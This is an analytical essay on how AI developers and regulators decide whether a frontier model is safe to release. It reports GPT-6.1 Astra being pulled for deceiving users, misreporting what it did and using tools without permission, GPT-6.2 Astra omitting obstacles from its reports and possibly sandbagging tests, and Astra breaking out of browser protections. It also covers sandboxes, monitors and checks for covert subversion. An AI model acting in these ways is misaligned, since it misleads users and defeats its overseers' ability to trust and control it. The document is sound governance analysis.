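OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper reported that the model had regressed in two areas, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, and was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes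 used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

This account suggests a floor at the predecessor's level, but Jain also described OpenAI's own standard. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting to users. Jain added that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off, which does not fit well with a strict floor.

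OpenAI most likely learned from the comparison with GPT-6 Astra what had gone wrong, then judged the result against its own standard. It has not said what score would have been high enough. It may have set the standard at or near GPT-6 Astra's level, in which case the two rules would lead to almost the same decisions. However, its next release shows that it does not block every model that regresses on some property.

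OpenAI kept the underlying base model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

### What supported the release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later, and compared it with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model it had released. The choice matters because a developer that used GPT-6.1 Astra as the baseline instead could have presented a partial repair as progress.

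According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those of agentic work, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, although a model can omit an obstacle without making a false claim about its actions.

GPT-6.2 Astra also regressed in resisting jailbreaks. In response, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses, and thezvi says this partly solved the problem. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthened containment during internal training and testing, and restricted access to the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests.

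The case for releasing GPT-6.2 Astra therefore combined roughly unchanged alignment with stronger controls outside the model. This can be reasonable, since people are exposed to the whole system, not the model alone. But the controls have to compensate for the model's greater capability as well as for the regressions. It was the first model OpenAI released that met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, a measure of how far a model can speed up AI research. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading and the challenge grows as models improve.

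### Staged reviews and safety cases

The day after the launch, OpenAI described its release process in more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The process divides a model's development into research, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

OpenAI changes its protections from one stage to the next. During research, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computing environments). It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. As a model gains wider access, its alignment and the product controls become more important. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the protections together are enough for what the model can do and what it has access to.

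That question concerns an absolute level of risk, so a comparison with an older model can't answer it alone. OpenAI has begun to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other safety-critical industries already use them. In guidelines from September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power (quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

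The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. They recommend checking the training data and graders for rewards that encourage cheating, limiting how often a model may recognise tests before work has to stop, and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do. As thezvi summarises them, they also call for written dissents, approval by senior leaders (including the head of safety and the chief scientist), and the ability to return to an earlier version. thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give the board and some technical staff the power to block a training run.

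A floor can support one step in a safety case. Suppose a developer argues that a new coding agent is safe because it oversteps no more often than the old one, which caused no serious harm in a year of use. The argument depends on the new agent doing similar work with similar permissions. If the new agent works unsupervised for ten times as long, or can change systems that the old one could only read, the old agent's year without serious harm is much weaker evidence that the new one is safe. OpenAI says more generally that evidence sufficient for one generation of models may not be sufficient for the next.

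Outside assessors will examine part of OpenAI's reasoning. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, by examining four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
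- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use depends on the claim about monitors, so the decline in monitorability weakens both.

Apollo Research expects its assessment to take four months, and OpenAI signed the agreements only a day before it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The findings therefore could not have supported the decision to release that model, though they can inform later decisions. thezvi also objects that the assessors receive only the access each evaluation needs, although Altman had promised them the same access as employees.

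### The "similarly safe or safer" provision in Europe

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses a baseline to determine how much new testing a model needs. Developers can follow the voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which may pose "systemic risks" such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

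A developer that signs the code must normally get qualified independent evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk. It may skip this testing for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer must still do its own assessment of that risk and report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.

The code calls the baseline a "safe reference model". The model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out or have gone through the code's full process of assessing and reducing risk. In the second case, the developer must have found the risk acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

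The new model must then meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks of its capabilities, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference that could be expected to increase the risk, such as weaker safeguards or access to new tools.

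The benchmark condition sets a maximum on capability, whereas most limits on safety scores set a minimum. Better behaviour therefore can't make up for a material increase in a dangerous ability. GPT-6 Astra was far better than Sol at finding and exploiting security flaws, so it could not qualify for the exemption on cyberattacks, however much better aligned it was. It might still qualify for an exemption on a different risk, because the code treats each risk separately.

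The provision makes most sense for minor updates and smaller versions of existing models, where a full outside evaluation might mostly repeat old results. It also partly addresses the objection that a floor protects a bad status quo, since a recent reference model must have passed an absolute test of acceptable risk. This protection is weaker for older models, which can qualify as reference models without having gone through the full process. The baseline could also drift if each exempted model becomes the reference for the next.

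OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models that fall under the EU's rules on systemic risk or California's law on frontier AI. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses only internally, where the concern is that a model could get around oversight.

### When competitors set the baseline

Some company policies use other developers' conduct as the baseline. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep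 its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Anthropic's equivalent policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, changed in a similar direction with version 3 in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's clause concerns whether it must stop, unlike OpenAI's, which concerns how strong its safeguards must be.

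Both companies think that a careful developer achieves little by holding back alone, because attackers can use a competitor's model if it already offers the same dangerous ability with weaker protection. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause, the least careful ones will set the pace. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said that its own pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

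Critics object that the baseline can then fall for everyone. Suppose a competitor's poorly protected model allows 100 successful cyberattacks a year. A second poorly protected model that is equally useful to attackers might add only 10, because most attackers already use the first. The second company can truthfully say that weakening its safeguards barely changes the total. But the first company now has much less reason to strengthen its own safeguards. Doing so would prevent only 10 attacks a year instead of 100, because most of the attackers would switch to the second model.

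OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the competitor's, which prevents a race to ever lower levels but still allows a large drop. If OpenAI blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor blocked 50%, OpenAI could in principle drop to 60% and remain stricter. The condition on overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition. The clause may also change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its safety rules in August.

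A competitor's behaviour can also justify more caution. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic should hold back its next large models until the end of the year unless OpenAI released an upgrade or somebody else caught up. Each company could then hold back with less risk of falling behind the other. Such an arrangement can collapse as soon as one company releases a new model, and a formal agreement might cause problems under competition law.

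### Absolute thresholds and shared limits

Unlike a baseline, a capability threshold requires safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, whatever earlier or competing models can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create unprecedented routes. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, the company must sufficiently minimise the risks of a High model before releasing it, and must do so for a Critical model during development as well.

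In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert assessment, it broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, so the company had to strengthen its safeguards. It would have had the same duty if Sol had been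 equally dangerous, but a floor at Sol's level would have required no improvement in that case.

Whether a model has crossed the threshold depends on tests that can disagree. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's simpler tests of biological capability showed a slight fall, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, according to thezvi, who suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and did less well than it could have. A model can also become more deceptive without gaining any dangerous ability, and so without crossing the threshold. Once a model does cross it, somebody must still decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

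| Rule | What it can answer | What it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Floor at the previous model's level | Has a tested property become worse? | Was the previous model safe enough? |
| EU provision | Can a developer rely on an earlier model's assessment and skip new outside testing? | How should it make a more dangerous model safe? |
| Competitor clause | How much would this release add to harm that is already possible? | Is the total harm from all developers acceptable? |
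| Capability threshold | When does a model need stronger safeguards? | Has its behaviour become worse in other ways? |
| Safety case | Does the evidence support this particular use? | Has everybody overlooked an important risk? |

Common standards could reduce the pressure on developers to match their least careful competitor. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's call for "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards", which would be absolute minimums for every developer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to create a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

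In December 2026, according to InfoCom, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its model passed each limit. For the first limit, the main criterion would be whether people can still monitor the model. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but the proposal does not say who would enforce them.

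OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower scores are better. Pachocki accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.
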